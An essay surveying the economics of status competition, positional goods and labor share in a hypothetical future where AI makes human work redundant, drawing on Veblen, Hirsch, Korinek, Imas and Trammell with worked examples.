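# Status competition and human agency when AI makes labor redundant

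## Status, positional goods and redundant labor

Status competition is rivalry among people for rank in one another's eyes. Social scientists have studied it for more than a century, mostly to understand why people in rich societies keep striving and comparing themselves with others long after they have enough to eat. If artificial intelligence could do all paid work more cheaply than people, most goods might become plentiful, but rank would stay as scarce as ever, because one person moves up only when another moves down. Understanding what people would then compete over, and how that competition would affect human work and influence, requires both the theory of status and the economics of automation, and few writers have worked on both.

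### Rank and the goods that carry it

Status here means a person's rank in the eyes of others. The most admired pupil in a school class has high status, and loses some of it when a newcomer becomes more admired. Money cannot buy status directly, but it can buy things that tend to impress people.

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have, or whose supply cannot grow. A seafront house is an example, because builders cannot add more shoreline. The encyclopedia entry *Positional economy* gives the examples of a company presidency and a Super Bowl ticket, which not everyone can have however productive a country becomes.

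People with relative preferences care about how their income or consumption compares with other people's, as well as about its absolute level. *Positional goods and legal orderings* (Pagano and Vatiero, 2018) gives the example, taken from earlier economists, of a driver who wants a car that is big enough for the family and also bigger than the neighbors' car. The paper also describes San Gimignano, a small town in Tuscany, where the leading families once built about eighty towers that were no use as homes or fortifications. The towers displayed power and wealth, and taller ones did this better. Economists call this kind of spending, which is meant to be seen, conspicuous consumption.

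The "or" in the definition of a positional good joins ideas that scholars often keep apart. Fred Hirsch, the British economist who coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed unless quality falls. The American economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of their kind, such as a good suit. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift apply it to goods whose worth depends on how much the owner has relative to others, and one of their main examples is legal representation. Legal representation is also a contest good, meaning that it is useful because one has more of it than one's rival.

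People want access to the sea for its own sake, and as Tyssedal points out, they would bid against each other for it even if none of them cared about rank. Eliminating envy would therefore not end positional competition.

Where people do care about rank, pursuing it can make them worse off. Pagano and Vatiero show this with two workers who each choose between a safe job and a dangerous, better-paid one. To illustrate with made-up numbers, the safe job pays 10 and the dangerous job pays 12, but the danger is as bad as losing 3. The dangerous job is therefore worth 9, and both workers choose the safe one. If out-earning the other worker is also worth 2, and being out-earned is as bad as losing 2, a worker who alone takes the dangerous job gets 11 and the other gets 8. Each worker is then better off taking the dangerous job whatever the other does, getting 11 rather than 10 if the other chooses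 the safe job and 9 rather than 8 if the other chooses the dangerous one. Both take the dangerous job and end up with 9 instead of 10, and neither out-earns the other.

### Why growth does not end the contest

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that no general increase in wealth, however evenly spread, could satisfy people's desire for it, because they accumulate mainly to compare well with others. Someone who falls below the usual standard of their neighborhood or class is dissatisfied, while someone who reaches it soon gets used to it and strains to get further above the average. If people wanted wealth only for food and comfort, Veblen reasoned, industry might one day become efficient enough to satisfy them. But he thought the root of the want was "the desire of every one to excel every one else".

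Veblen's argument is logically strong, since not everyone can be above average, but he supported its psychological claim with observation and illustration rather than measurement. He acknowledged that people also want comfort, security and power, and that they dislike futile effort. How much of human striving is about rank is an important empirical question.

Hirsch reached a similar conclusion by looking at supply. He divided the economy into material and positional parts. In the material economy, producers can keep raising output per hour of labor, so food, clothing and furniture become cheap and common. In the positional economy, producers face limits that are physical (the coast is only so long) or social (a secluded beach is no longer secluded once crowds arrive). As incomes rise and people satisfy their basic needs, they turn to positional goods.

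A town has a thousand families and ten seafront houses. If better machines multiply every family's income by five, measured in bread or telephones, and families keep offering the same share of income for a seafront house, the ten highest bidders still get the houses, at five times the price in those goods. Positional goods such as these houses have become more expensive relative to ordinary goods. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, makes the same point against the idea that AI will make everything cheap. When one relative price falls, another must rise. He expects land to gain in value and thinks people will still care whether a painting is the original, partly because originals are scarce and so confer status.

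Competition for positional goods can take forms other than an auction. If nobody controls access, the good becomes crowded, as when new suburbs cut an older one off from the countryside. When employers select by qualification, candidates study longer to get the jobs their parents got with less schooling. Hirsch compares the whole process to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better, an image that gave Emerich's (1977) review, *Progress on Tiptoe*, its title.

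Some goods that look positional are not entirely so. In *Note Biografiche*, Hirsch's son, Donald Hirsch, looked back at the book about twenty-five years later and argued that education is only partly a race for the best jobs, since a better-educated workforce can also make everyone more productive. That argument weakens if AI makes human skill unimportant to production.

*Are there Social Limits to Growth?* (Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg, 1998) raises a sharper objection to Hirsch by showing that, contrary to his claim, families do not necessarily spend a growing proportion of their income on positional goods as they get richer. Growth makes status more expensive, and people often buy less of something when its price rises. In the paper's simplest model, a person's well-being is ln(*c*) + ln(*s*), where *c* is consumption and *s* is that consumption divided by the average. When everyone has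 the same income, one more unit of consumption brings a benefit of 1/*c* directly and another 1/*c* through status, so status accounts for half of the benefit whether the society is rich or poor.

In a more general version, the direct benefit divided by the status benefit equals *c* raised to a power γ, and the outcome depends on the sign of γ. If γ is negative, status and consumption are poor substitutes. Comfort does not make up for low status, and people spend a growing share of their resources competing for it. If γ is positive, people settle for comfort when status takes too many resources to gain, and that share shrinks. Brekke and colleagues also note that poor societies have had fierce status contests too. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, burned blankets and canoes to shame rivals who could not afford to destroy as much.

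With abundance, people would probably have to give up more ordinary goods to obtain a given rank. Theory alone cannot settle whether they would also spend more of their lives pursuing rank, because that depends on their preferences.

### What it means for labor to be redundant

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call human labor redundant when machines can replace it for less than it costs to keep a person alive. Suppose that food, housing and other necessities cost $1,000 a month. If a machine can do a worker's job for $4,000 a month, an employer has no commercial reason to pay the worker more than that for the same output, but the worker can still live well enough on $4,000. If the cost of the machine falls to $800, the worker can compete only by accepting a wage that does not cover the necessities.

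Wages could fall quickly. Korinek and Juelfs imagine that replacing human labor in its most expensive use costs $1 billion at first, that subsistence costs $1,000, and that the cost of the machines halves every two years. That cost would have to fall by a factor of a million to reach subsistence, which takes about twenty halvings, or forty years. If it halved every year, it would take about twenty years. Necessities would probably get cheaper too, and labor becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of living.

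Labor redundancy can be strong or weak. Under strong redundancy, machines can do every economically valuable task for less than it costs a person to subsist. Under weak redundancy, some tasks still need people, but so few that the going wage falls below subsistence. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of an economy that needs someone to press the on-switch every morning. Labor is essential in that economy, but nearly everyone is unable to earn a living from it. A preference for human service would therefore keep wages above subsistence only if it created a large demand for labor, not just some.

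Economists often argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, as poor countries do when they trade with rich ones. Korinek and Juelfs respond that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and does not address whether they earn enough to live on. Korinek compares workers to horses, which kept a comparative advantage after the combustion engine arrived but lost most of their economic value.

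### Lower wages, a smaller share, no work

People who worry about automation often confuse three different outcomes: falling wages, a falling labor share and the absence of paid work. The labor share is the fraction of all income paid for human work. Suppose an economy with a fixed number of workers produces 100, of which workers receive 60. If output grows to 500 and workers receive 150, the labor share falls from 60% to 30%, but workers earn two and a half times as much. If they instead receive 40, wages fall even though output has grown.

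According to research that Korinek and Juelfs cite, the labor share has declined in most countries in recent decades, and real wages have stagnated or fallen for large groups of less-educated American workers. In one simulation that Korinek describes, AI automates all tasks within twenty years. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. In another, a burst of automation lowers wages, but machines still cannot do some tasks, and wages recover as capital accumulates.

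Labor is redundant in Korinek and Juelfs's sense when jobs do not pay a living wage, even if the jobs still exist. People may also stop working while wages are still decent, because their income from capital or public benefits is high enough that they would rather have the time. Some may keep a job that pays almost nothing because they like the company or the structure it gives their day. But if labor is redundant, people without capital or benefits could not survive on the market wage. Whether everyone has plenty would therefore depend on how a society divides income as well as on what its machines can make.

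### How far AI has come

None of this has happened yet. In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs judged that AI was nowhere near able to do all human work, but it has advanced a long way since. In 2024 Korinek cited systems that solved problems at the level of a silver medalist in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2026 AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies' systems had achieved perfect scores. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

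AI has so far affected employment much less than its capabilities might suggest, and mainly among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found weaker permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no discernible fall in total headcount. Full redundancy of labor is still a hypothetical premise, and the evidence about status comes from societies where most adults work for a living.

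### Agency, and five answers

Agency is the ability to make one's own choices and have them affect what happens. Both individuals and humanity as a whole can have it, and one can gain agency while the other loses it. Someone with a generous income and no job may have more say over each day than any office worker does now. But if governments and companies no longer need people's taxes, labor or consent, humanity may be losing control over its future even as each individual feels freer. A society could also keep firm collective control of its machines while leaving its members very little choice about how to live.

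Writing that bears on status competition after AI makes labor redundant falls into five positions, some of which are compatible. The first is that status-seeking will keep human work in demand, because people who want to stand out will pay for human-intrinsic goods, which are goods and services valued partly because a human provides them, such as a live concert. The second is less hopeful about wages and holds that people will compete through wealth instead, using land, original art and capital as marks of rank, with little need for anyone's labor. The third is that competition for rank will lead to conflict, a danger that *Polycentric status contests* raises for rich societies in general. The fourth is that status-seeking will hand control to AI, as people who are afraid of falling behind slip into voluntary dependence, giving up decisions until they can no longer easily take them back.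 This would add to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states that no longer need human participation. The fifth is that societies can make status competition harmless by steering it into contests that do little damage and by giving people many different ways to rank well.

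## The case that status-seeking keeps human work in demand

The case for continued human work starts from what people want to buy, whereas debates about automation usually start from production and the claim that employers will stop hiring if machines can make everything more cheaply than people can. In *A world without work?*, the economist Alfano and the political philosopher Maffettone (2025) use a thought experiment to argue that buyers who care about their rank would seek out human labor because machines had made nearly everything else cheap.

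### A machine that makes everything

Suppose someone invents a machine that produces any good or service on request, at no cost, and at first only some people have one. Output of whatever the owners request most soars, while the rest of the economy goes on as before. Alfano and Maffettone analyze this phase using Baumol's cost disease, which the American economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When productivity rises in one part of the economy, work whose productivity does not rise becomes more expensive. To use made-up numbers, say an hour of work yields either one shirt or one haircut, and the two cost the same. Better machinery then raises output to ten shirts an hour. If shirtmakers' wages rise in step, barbershops have to match them or lose their barbers, and a haircut comes to cost as much as ten shirts, although barbers work no differently from before. As the machine spreads,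 more and more kinds of work become expensive for the same reason. Alfano and Maffettone concede that labor could become so expensive in this phase that demand for it falls.

Once everyone has a machine, the price of anything it can make drops to zero, and firms lose their reason to exist. Free goods then stop conferring status. A pair of €870 Prada sneakers can impress people today, but it wouldn't if all the neighbors could have the same shoes for free. If people still want to outrank one another, they need something that remains scarce, and human time does, because everyone has only 24 hours a day. Buyers would therefore look for goods and services that contain more human time, such as a chair that a carpenter spent a week on, so there would still be demand for what economists already call work.

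Buyers could not pay the carpenter with anything the machine makes, since the carpenter can have it for nothing. Alfano and Maffettone conclude that buyers would pay largely with their own time, and would use money so that a violin teacher who wants a chair does not have to find a carpenter who wants violin lessons. Some people's hours would fetch much more than others', depending on their skills and what buyers like, but the population as a whole would get back only as many hours as it gave. Someone whose time was worth no more than average could not keep acquiring other people's time the way people now acquire clothes, so the contest would favor those whose skill or company others already prized.

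Alfano and Maffettone admit that the argument fails if the machine can copy human beings, because human time would then be as abundant as everything else. They think very long lives would weaken the argument less, because even people who might live forever could die in an accident and would still rather have some things today than in a thousand years.

Human time confers status only if other people can tell it went into the product, so imitation might cause trouble long before copying does. To show how much people value handmade goods, Alfano and Maffettone mention that the British shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt offers embroidered initials on machine-made shirts. But the example also shows how easily a seller can fake the signs of handwork.

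Goods other than human time, such as seafront land, would also be scarce, and people could compete for them without employing anyone. Alfano and Maffettone call time one of the few things that would remain scarce, and their example of a good in fixed supply is a Van Gogh painting.

A larger limitation is that the thought experiment gives a reason for work to survive only once everyone has a machine and nobody needs a wage. People are most at risk before then, when those without a machine must sell their labor to those who have one. Alfano and Maffettone do not model how wealth would change hands during this transition. Labor could be redundant, in Korinek and Juelfs's sense, for decades before everyone has a machine.

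### Cheap goods and richer buyers

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) reasons that if AI makes standard goods cheap, people's real incomes rise because every dollar buys more. As people get richer, they devote a larger share of their spending to what Imas calls the relational sector, the goods and services whose value depends partly on the person providing them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts as well as the arts. In a June 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the example of a doctor. Software might take over the insurance forms and the calls to drug companies, but patients might still pay extra for a human to tell them the diagnosis and support them.

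The historical model for this is the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Farms became far more productive, but people can eat only so much, so money and workers moved to other sectors. Economists call this structural change and distinguish two causes. A price effect occurs when shirts get cheaper relative to haircuts and people do not buy enough extra shirts to offset the lower price, so a larger share of spending goes to haircuts. Baumol's cost disease works this way. An income effect would occur even if all prices fell together, because a family that can afford more of everything tends to spend a larger share of its budget on restaurants and a smaller share on bread.

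Imas stresses income effects and cites an estimate that they explain over 75% of past structural change. The estimate comes from the July 2019 revision of *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, a working paper by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015), who fitted a model of demand to postwar data from 39 countries, from Ghana to the United States. The figure is a share of the shift in employment that their model predicts. They put it at over 73% in a June 2020 version, and in the abstract of their 2021 article they attribute "the bulk" of the change within countries to income effects. They also report that an earlier study by the economist Timo Boppart found income and price effects about equally important.

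The exact percentage matters less to Imas's argument than how the data are grouped. The main estimates divide the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services, and services include trucking and banking, where few customers care who does the work. Until recently, only people could do most of these jobs. The estimate is good evidence that people change what they buy as they get richer, but not evidence that they will still want a human provider once a machine can do the job as well.

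Imas has more direct evidence, though it has a similar weakness. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for categories such as eating out, entertainment and education. But that money paid for the food or the qualification as well as the waiter's or teacher's company. Starbucks is a clearer example. The company tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided that this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. But it is only one company, and its customers were comparing baristas with the machines of the mid-2020s.

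Imas told Patel that human work will last only if replacing the person makes the product itself less valuable, and only if this holds for enough jobs. Horses, he said, lost their place in transport because travelers cared only about getting there. He added that economists do not have the data to know whether human work meets this condition. His own experiments suggest that it does for art prints, but *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that telling buyers which computer games had human designers did not make them willing to pay more for those games.

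In Imas's account, status is one reason demand for human work would not run out, because people want some things more when others cannot have them. This turns Veblen's argument about insatiable wants into a source of jobs. One objection, from Brekke and colleagues, is that people may settle for comfort when status becomes expensive.

One objection is that when factories made cloth and furniture cheap, most handweavers and cabinetmakers lost their livelihoods instead of becoming sought-after providers of luxuries. Imas replies that households at the time were too poor to care who had made a shirt, and chose the cheap one. He thinks that once basic goods cost very little, spending can turn back toward human makers. His explanation fits the facts, but so does the simpler one that most people never cared much about the maker. The growth of teaching and nursing does not show which is right, because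 machines could not do those jobs.

Imas claims only that labor's share of income will not shrink to zero. He thinks it may well fall from its present level, and he acknowledges that land, energy and computing power could absorb much of what people spend. His claim would hold even if workers as a group received 3% of all income and the owners of everything else received the rest. He also limits the argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on exporting standard goods could lose their customers without having the income to support a relational sector of their own.

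### A worked example of a rising labor share

The labor share could in principle do much better than that. The economist Philip Trammell gives a simple example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People consume only two things, the output of machines (*K*) and human labor (*L*), and their well-being is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

In this example, machine output can add at most 10 to people's well-being, and labor can add at most 1. They can live very well without any human services and have only a mild taste for them.

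To find the labor share, one needs prices. Buyers adjust their purchases until the last dollar spent on each thing brings the same benefit, so the price of each is proportional to the benefit of one more unit. That benefit is 10e^(−*K*) for machine output and e^(−*L*) for labor. If the supply of labor stays at *L* = 1, its price is e^(−1), or about 0.368, and because there is one unit of it, total spending on labor is also 0.368. Spending on machine output is its quantity times its price, *K* × 10e^(−*K*). The labor share is therefore

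0.368 / (0.368 + 10*K*e^(−*K*)).

| Machine output *K* | Price of one unit, 10e^(−*K*) | Spending on machine output | Spending on labor | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.368 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.337 | 0.368 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.368 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, machine output doubles and its price falls by a factor of about 150, so total spending on it nearly vanishes. People consume so much of it that another unit is worth almost nothing to them. Workers also gain in absolute terms, because the wage for one unit of labor buys a tenth of a unit of machine output in the first row, about five and a half in the second and about 810 in the third.

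Before reaching this result, the labor share falls from 29% when machine output is scarce (*K* = 0.1) to 9% at *K* = 1, and then starts to recover. If the real economy behaved like this, people could watch the labor share decline for a long time and wrongly conclude that it was heading for zero.

The result depends on a ceiling on how much machine output can improve people's well-being. If well-being instead rose with the logarithm of *K*, which has no ceiling, the price of machine output would halve whenever its quantity doubled, so spending on it and the labor share would both stay constant. If people tired of machine output even more slowly, the labor share would fall. Trammell expects new inventions to keep raising the ceiling, so he rejects the prediction of a high labor share.

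Nobody in this example cares about rank. A mild liking for live music is enough to produce the numbers, as long as people have all they want of everything else. Adding status could strengthen or weaken the result. People might keep wanting more human attention because each wants more than the neighbors have, or they might compete for land and old paintings, which the example leaves out.

### Verified humans as luxury goods

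Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a similar prediction in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that AI can learn any task whose results someone can measure, and they expect the price of such work to fall toward the cost of the computing it takes. Some people will still earn money by checking what AI produces and accepting liability for it, as a doctor might for an automated diagnosis. Others will work in what Catalini and colleagues call the "status games economy", where buyers pay for human connection, a product's origin and deliberate scarcity.

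In that economy, proof that a real person took part becomes a Veblen good, which people want more of as its price rises because the price is impressive. Making coffee by hand becomes a kind of performance that shows the customer attention and care. Live theater gains because the actors might fail and cannot play to everyone at once, features that once made it inefficient. On this view, human labor survives because it is scarce. Catalini and colleagues expect cryptographic records to address faked handwork by certifying where a product came from and whether a human was involved. Their claims about status are a forecast, which they do not support with data on what people buy.

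McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, distinguish between a price premium for human work and a Veblen effect. There is some experimental evidence that buyers pay more for verified human work than for a comparable machine product. A true Veblen effect also requires that raising the price makes people want the work more. They expect such effects in some markets but acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically documented them for human-made goods competing with AI.

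The difference matters for jobs. If tutors get cheaper, parents who think people teach better than machines will hire more of them, but parents who hire a tutor to impress their friends will lose interest once everyone has one. A service that confers status by being exclusive can charge high fees, but it can employ many people only if households compete by each trying to buy a little more human attention than the next. Alfano and Maffettone's argument depends on that kind of competition, and whether it would develop is an open question.

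### Whose time, and on what terms

Even a high labor share would not guarantee most people a living. Trammell notes in an essay for Forethought that a few top entertainers could earn nearly all labor income, while everyone else's wages dwindled as a fraction of the economy. McGurk and Khachaturov likewise expect that the market for verified human work may pay well per hour but support few livelihoods. This is close to what Korinek and Juelfs call weak redundancy. Nursing, teaching and care are more promising sources of widespread employment than concerts, because each worker can serve only a limited number of people. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in sectors of this broad kind.

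The buyers would mostly be rich. In Trammell's example, there are five units of machine output and one unit of labor per person, and the average budget is 1. At the resulting prices, someone with a budget below about 0.38 buys no human labor, while someone with an enormous budget spends about five-sixths of it on labor. McGurk and Khachaturov point out that if AI moves income from wages to capital, the people who can afford human services will increasingly be the owners of AI and other capital. Most workers would then be selling services they could not afford.

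The money also might not reach the people who do the work. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate share of care work, and McGurk and Khachaturov warn that others may collect the gains as human care becomes scarcer and more valuable. If online platforms control the certificates that prove a worker is human, they can keep much of the extra income, and workers who leave a platform may lose the record they have built up. Proving that a person did the work could also require watching that person constantly. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want certificates that workers can take with them and that do not depend on continuous monitoring.

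Whether such work would give people agency depends largely on whether they could refuse it. Alfano and Maffettone think the machine would act like a generous welfare state, letting workers who already had everything they needed turn down dull or degrading jobs. They also think some would find purpose in giving other people what they want, including status. That is plausible where everyone has a machine or a secure income. Without either, a person whose job is to be visibly human has to keep pleasing whoever is paying. McGurk and Khachaturov describe this as selling one's personhood and see it as a new form of subordination. Imas, too, notes that a tailor or teacher whose human touch customers value may still be "selling relational labor to capital".

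Influence over society is a separate matter, and linking it to status work is an inference that goes beyond what these authors claim. Workers have often won concessions by refusing to do work that companies and governments needed. If the attendants of a rich household went on strike, the household would lose some prestige and pleasant company, but its machines would still produce food and electricity. In the conversation with Patel, Imas worries that people who live on a government check depend on whoever is in power, and he sees being able to earn a living from one's labor as a protection against this. Status work would preserve some of that protection by giving people a second source of income. But if most of the customers belonged to a small class of owners, workers would become less dependent on officials partly by relying on those owners instead.

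## The case that people will compete through wealth instead

In the rest of his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Philip Trammell explains why he does not expect the labor share to rise as it does in his two-good example. He thinks people's taste for human services will slow the fall in the labor share but not reverse it. He also sees status competition as a reason to doubt that the share will rise, because rich people can compete for rank by owning more than one another, and he thinks those who do will end up with most of the wealth. He leaves open whether wages would rise or collapse.

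### Other scarce things, and contests

The two-good example leaves out everything besides labor that would stay scarce. Along with beaches and historical artifacts, Trammell lists clear flight paths for private jets, products that patent holders deliberately keep scarce, and new inventions that factories cannot yet mass-produce. Any of these could absorb the income that the example gives to workers. They account for a small share of income today, but so do performers. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%.

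Contest goods, such as weapons, legal services and advertising, can keep their value even when machines make far more of them. A company that doubles its advertising wins customers from its rivals. If the rivals double theirs too, the company is roughly back where it started, with as much reason as before to add another 10%. In what Trammell regards as the natural central case, doubling the supply of a contest good halves its price, so total spending on it stays the same.

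Adding a contest good to the two-good example shows how much this could matter. The addition is only an illustration and does not come from Trammell's essay. A person's well-being becomes

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)) + *a* ln(*c*/*C*),

where *c* is the person's own amount of the contest good, *C* is the total amount in society, and *a* measures how much people care about the contest. In a large population, one person's purchases barely change the total, so an extra unit is worth *a*/*c* to its buyer. At that price, each person spends *c* × *a*/*c* = *a* on the contest, however much of the good machines produce. If *L* = 1, spending on labor is still about 0.37, and spending on ordinary machine output still dwindles as *K* grows. The labor share therefore tends to

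0.37 / (0.37 + *a*).

If *a* = 1, that is about 27% instead of nearly 100%. If *a* = 0.1, meaning people care much less about the contest, it is about 79%. If everyone buys the same amount and then everyone doubles it, *c*/*C* stays the same, so the extra weapons or advertisements make nobody better off.

Real contests may not fit this formula. Trammell suggests that once both sides in a lawsuit have enough lawyers, the evidence decides the case. Spending on lawyers would then shrink as a share of income. But in a war, if both forces are very large, luck might matter so little that the larger one nearly always wins. An extra weapon would then stay valuable however many there were, and military spending could take a growing share of income until almost nothing was left for labor. Trammell does not estimate which pattern is more common. He also assumes that machines do the fighting and the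 arguing. If juries trusted human lawyers more, some of the legal spending would go to people.

### The time that human services take

Many human services take the buyer's time as well as their money. The economist Gary Becker made this point in 1965, and Trammell applies it to a world in which machines offer much better ways to spend an afternoon. Trammell would pay not to watch most existing films, because he has better things to do. Similarly, he thinks rich people who prefer driverless taxis would not ride with a human driver even if the ride were free.

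His formula for this is

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*,

where *L* is now the fraction of a person's time that goes to human services and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. When machine output is plentiful, e^(−*K*) is close to zero. An hour with machines then brings *N* units of well-being, and an hour with a human provider brings 1. If *N* is 0.5, people choose the human. If *N* rises to 3, an hour of human service costs three units of enjoyment and gives back one, so people turn it down at any price. Appetite and physical stamina are limited too, and a dinner by a human cook uses up an appetite that a better machine-made dinner could have satisfied.

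The argument works best for services that take up the buyer's time, such as concerts and taxi rides. It is weaker for objects, because a chair that took a carpenter a week to make takes up no more of the buyer's time than any other chair. Trammell admits that people can "consume a lot of labor at once" when they listen to a song that took years to write, but he replies that handmade furniture takes up room that better furniture could use. Status could weaken the argument further, because someone who hires attendants to be seen with them may not mind that robots would be better company.

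### New things to want

Trammell uses soft drinks to show why he expects new inventions to keep people from tiring of what machines make. If the only sodas were Coke and 7Up, and the supply of 7Up kept growing while that of Coke stayed fixed, buyers would eventually spend nearly all their soda money on Coke. Americans now drink far more soda per person than they did a century ago. Coca-Cola can also limit the supply of its original drink to the most profitable amount, which workers could do with their labor only through a single union covering every industry. Yet the original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Its rivals invented many new drinks rather than flooding the market with one.

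He finds the same pattern over a much longer period. After a thousand years of growth, spending on singers is still close to zero as a share of the economy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that it would come to dominate, because people would get all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted while a song would take as much singing as ever. That didn't happen, largely because people can now buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. AI that can do research would invent new goods even faster. Trammell adds that research might also absorb a growing share of income. He cites the economist Hubmer's finding that new technology has pushed down labor's share of American income, even though richer households buy more labor-intensive goods.

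In making the comparison with Coke, Trammell assumes part of what he needs to show, which is that a machine can satisfy someone who wants a person, as a new soda can satisfy someone who wants a sweet drink. He concedes that a machine may not, since people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs play it. He replies that buyers have also been attached to champagne from Champagne and ale from Trappist monasteries, and newer drinks gained ground anyway. This history gives reason to doubt that being human will be enough to keep a product ahead of all its substitutes, but it doesn't show whether people will accept machines in place of human nurses.

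### Winning rank by owning more

Trammell accepts that rich people will at first compete for status by bidding up the prices of scarce things, including human labor. But they can also win status with assets that earn money. A useless monument or a crowd of attendants produces no income, whereas a sports team, a newspaper or a famous hotel can impress people and still bring in a return, though a lower one than the owner could get elsewhere. He suspects this is partly why Elon Musk bought Twitter and Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin. In the purest case, people compete for a higher place in the wealth rankings.

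People who compete for status by accumulating wealth get richer than those who compete by spending it. Suppose two people each have $1 billion, invested at 10% a year. Each year, one spends 3% of what they had at the start of the year on artists, attendants and parties, so their fortune grows at 7%. The other spends almost nothing, so theirs grows at about 10%. After 50 years they have about $29 billion and $117 billion, or 20% and 80% of the total. After a century the saver has about 94%.

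By then the spender is paying far more for human services than at the start, so the people who provide them may be doing well. But over the first 50 years, this annual spending falls from 1.5% of the two fortunes combined to about 0.6%. The economy comes to reflect the saver's tastes, although neither person's preferences have changed. Trammell writes that two people competing over their stocks of capital could, in principle, drive the labor share to zero once machines can build machines without human help. Their demand for capital would hold up its price even after everyone else had enough.

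Some of Trammell's own examples count against this view. Fans watch a football team because its players are human, so an owner who wants to show off a winning team has to pay human players. Only competition over total wealth would require no human work.

It is also unclear how much status a very large fortune would bring if nobody could see it being used. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes fun of the ambition to own a slightly bigger moon than everyone else. He notes that people have forgotten the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem at the time of Jesus, but still name their daughters after St. Veronica, who according to tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face. But Alexander is giving advice about what to want, and Trammell's mechanism would work even if most people did not admire wealth,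 as long as a few cared about outdoing one another and rarely spent.

### Inheritance when wages no longer matter

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) take up the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, for example, another hammer is worth little and another worker is worth a lot. If robots could use the hammers, accumulating capital would no longer have these effects, and Trammell and Patel expect that inequality would then grow without limit unless governments redistributed wealth.

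The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

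In practice, people hold different mixes of assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house is of little use in an automated economy. Company shares would gain more. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. The fastest-growing firms are often private, and small investors usually cannot buy into them.

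Inheritance would then matter much more than it does today. Young people can now start with nothing, earn wages and save, and a family that wastes its fortune can rebuild it by working. If wages were negligible compared with income from capital, a child's economic position would depend on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much they passed on. An heir who spent the fortune could almost never recover it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that prevent heirs from spending quickly. Eventually, they argue, most wealth would belong to people who start out rich, save nearly everything, take the amount of risk that maximizes long-run growth, and restrict their heirs' spending.

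They offer this strategy to readers who care more about their place in the future wealth distribution than about what they will be able to afford. Anyone who followed it would have to live far below their means indefinitely.

### Would the fortunes last?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that capital's rising share of income need not reach 100%. Labor's share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or if capital keeps growing forever relative to labor. Capital keeps growing only while an extra machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and compensate its owner for saving rather than spending. Rapid progress raises that required return because it makes machines obsolete quickly. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, a machine has to earn 33% of its value a year, however many machines already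 exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

This is a good reason not to treat a labor share of zero as inevitable. It is a weaker objection to the prediction that wealth will concentrate, since patient savers could still pull ahead of everyone else even if labor received 20% or 30% of income. Albrecht also acknowledges that savers might accept lower returns if they became more patient as they got richer. Competition over wealth rankings could have a similar effect, because someone who saves to stay ahead of others has a reason to save besides the return. But it would not remove the cost of replacing obsolete machines.

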